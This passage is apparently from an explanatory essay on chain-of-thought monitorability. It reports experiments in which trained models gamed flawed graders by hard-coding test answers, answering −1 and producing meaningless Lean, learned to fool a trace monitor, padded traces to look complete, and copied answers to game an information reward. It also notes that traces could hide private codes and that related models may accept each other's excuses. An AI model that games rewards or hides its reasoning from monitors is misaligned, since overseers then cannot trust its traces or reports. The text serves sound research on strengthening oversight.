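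Monitorability held up in the frontier training runs that OpenAI tracked in 2025, so spillover does not seem to have caused a general collapse. But smaller experiments show that a trace can become misleading when training rewards only the output.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three kinds of task, each with a deliberate flaw in the grader:

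- In MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the model could see the two tests that its code had to pass. It could write a general solution or just return the two expected answers. A hidden third test distinguished the two.
- In BigMath, the model had to solve difficult mathematics problems, but the grader accepted any negative number as correct.
- In Lean4, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The grader checked only whether the result was valid Lean, so a meaningless statement could earn the full reward.

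When models were rewarded only for passing the flawed grader, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on BigMath and Lean4. The models wrote seemingly genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. No reward had encouraged them to hide anything. A likely explanation is that exploiting the flaw took no reasoning. A model can answer −1 to a hard problem whatever its trace contains, so the reward does not encourage it to keep the trace and answer consistent.

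The results show that a developer can follow the masking rule and still end up with traces that mislead a monitor. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such traces, because the researchers made cheating easy to discover by hinting at the flaw in the BigMath prompt and showing the MBPP model examples of cheating before reinforcement learning.

### One model to reason and another to answer

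A developer can reduce the spillover from credit assignment by applying each reward only to the text it is meant to change. For example, a reward for correctness can apply to both the trace and the answer, while a deduction for rudeness applies only to the answer. In the shortcut example, the half-point deduction would no longer favour traces that omit the shortcut. But the same weights would still produce both the trace and the answer, so a habit learned in the answer could carry over to the trace.

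Using two models would remove that connection. One writes the trace, and the other reads it and writes the answer or takes the action. Developers can then train the answering model to be polite and follow policy without changing the reasoning model's weights. But if the reasoning model receives the answering model's full score, including deductions for tone, it will again learn to write whatever trace leads to polite answers. Developers should reward it only for whether the task succeeded.

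The second model adds cost, mainly because it has to read the trace. If writing costs $10 per million tokens and reading costs $2, for example, a 10,000-token trace costs $0.10 to write and $0.02 for the answering model to read. The developer also has to keep two sets of weights in memory. When an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, both models have to process nearly all of the growing transcript.

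Performance could also drop. In a single model, the answer can draw on the internal vectors from every earlier token. A separate answering model gets only the text, so it might have to repeat work that the reasoning model did but didn't write down. This is an advantage for monitoring, because the reasoning model can help only through text that a monitor can read. But the answering model could still ignore the trace and exploit a flawed test by itself, so the monitor would need to watch its actions as well.

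Puerto and colleagues used separate adapters for the trace and the answer on top of a shared model. This suggests a version that needs less storage, because most of the weights need only be stored once. If the developer keeps the shared weights fixed, training the answer's adapter can't change how the model writes its trace. Their experiments used fine-tuning and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the resources this separation would require in a large reinforcement learning run.

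Neither version would clearly prevent what happened on BigMath, where rewarding apparent success was enough on its own to make the trace diverge from the answer.

### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Anwar and colleagues try the opposite approach and add a reward that depends on the trace. Like the reward in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, it is based on the mutual information between the trace and the output. To estimate this, the training program samples 16 attempts at the same problem. For each attempt, it computes:

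information = log P(output given its own trace) − log (average P(output) over all 16 traces)

P is the probability that the model itself assigns to the output. Suppose some code has a probability of 0.8 given its own trace and 0.05 given each of the other 15 traces. The average probability is (0.8 + 15 × 0.05) / 16, or about 0.097, and the information is log(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1. If all 16 traces make the code equally likely, the information is log 1, or 0.

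The program divides this figure by the length of the output, so that the model doesn't gain by writing longer outputs. It then multiplies the result by a constant, a, and limits it to a maximum, b:

trace reward = min(a × information per token, b)

For MBPP, a is 20 and b is 0.5. If the code in the example is 100 tokens long, its trace earns 20 × 0.021, or about 0.42.

A model that writes convincing mathematics and then answers −1 gets almost nothing from this reward, because its trace makes −1 no more likely than the other traces do. The reward can be large when the trace works out the particular answer the model gives. It therefore discourages a mismatch between trace and output without anyone having to define cheating or label examples of it.

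To test the information reward under pressure, the researchers added a second reward whenever a monitor, which read only the prompt and the trace, judged that the model was not cheating. With the second reward but not the information reward, the MBPP model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. On all three tasks, monitoring became worse than with the task reward alone.

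Adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate on MBPP and BigMath. The MBPP model gradually stopped cheating, and the BigMath model never started. On Lean4, cheating fell substantially but did not disappear, and the reward was less effective at keeping the monitor accurate. Information in the trace was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy on that task to begin with, so increasing the information helped accuracy less.

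### Rewarding the monitor's accuracy instead

A more direct method is to reward traces that lead the monitor to the right conclusion. Anwar and colleagues gave a trace +1 if the monitor correctly judged whether the output was a hack and −1 if it didn't. An open plan to cheat would therefore earn +1, and a misleading trace −1.

This method requires knowing which outputs are hacks. The researchers knew because they had built the flaws, but a developer who could identify every hack could stop rewarding hacks. The researchers therefore treat the method as a standard of comparison. The information reward, which needs no labels identifying hacks, came close to it in final monitor accuracy on MBPP and BigMath.

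The information reward also has a weakness that the direct method doesn't. A trace can help predict an output without helping a monitor. For example, it might reveal the names of the variables in a program but not whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues express this as an equation:

information about the output = information about the property + remaining information about the output

The property might be whether the code is a hack. Training can increase the total by increasing only the remainder. The researchers show that monitoring can't get worse if training adds relevant information to the trace without removing any, but they acknowledge that real training might not meet this condition.

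### Can a trace learn to look informative?

A model trained on any reward that depends on the trace may learn to satisfy the reward without revealing more of its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues' experiment is a good example of this problem for rewards based on a judge's opinion. They had GPT-5.4-mini score how complete the final models' traces were, using Emmons and colleagues' coverage scale from 0 to 4.

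| Rewards used in training | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

On BigMath, the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate. The traces looked more complete but revealed less about whether the model was cheating. Rewarding coverage directly could have encouraged the same outcome. Legibility scores didn't show the problem either, since they stayed above 3.9 in every case.

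The information reward is harder to earn with a trace that only looks good, because no judge reads the trace. A model could still try to raise its score by copying its answer into the trace, but the researchers found no such copying in their main experiments. To see whether a model that understood the reward would copy its answer, they trained the open model gpt-oss-120b for 500 steps on difficult science questions, using three prompts. One was ordinary, another explained that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and the third described the calculation and how to exploit it.

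The answer appeared at least twice in 3.8% of traces with the ordinary prompt, 55.1% with the general explanation and 26.0% with the detailed one. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in about 1% of traces with either explanation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the information score. That may be too optimistic, because the score was about 26% higher with the general explanation than with the ordinary prompt, and most traces with the general explanation repeated the answer.

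Copying the answer into the trace, however often, earns no reward if all 16 attempts reach the same answer, because each trace then predicts the others' answers too. To earn more, a model has to vary its answers between attempts and match each trace to its own answer. That could reduce accuracy on questions with one right answer. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained on the information reward was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for one trained only on the task. But with the other two prompts, accuracy was at least 90% even with the information reward, so the drop may have another cause.

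Copying an answer does little harm to monitoring, since it makes the trace longer but not false. A private code would be worse, because the model could use the trace to predict the output perfectly while the monitor learned nothing from it. Anwar and colleagues say this did not generally happen in their tests but is possible in theory. Using a copy of the model as the monitor would make the code easier to understand, though AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on its predecessor's transcripts suggests that related models may also accept each other's excuses.

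A trace can also earn the information reward by giving false reasons for the output, as with the reward in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Anwar and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that the monitor is looking for something visible in the output, such as code that returns the expected answers to two tests. They say it is unclear whether the analysis applies when the monitor is looking for a property of the model's internal process.
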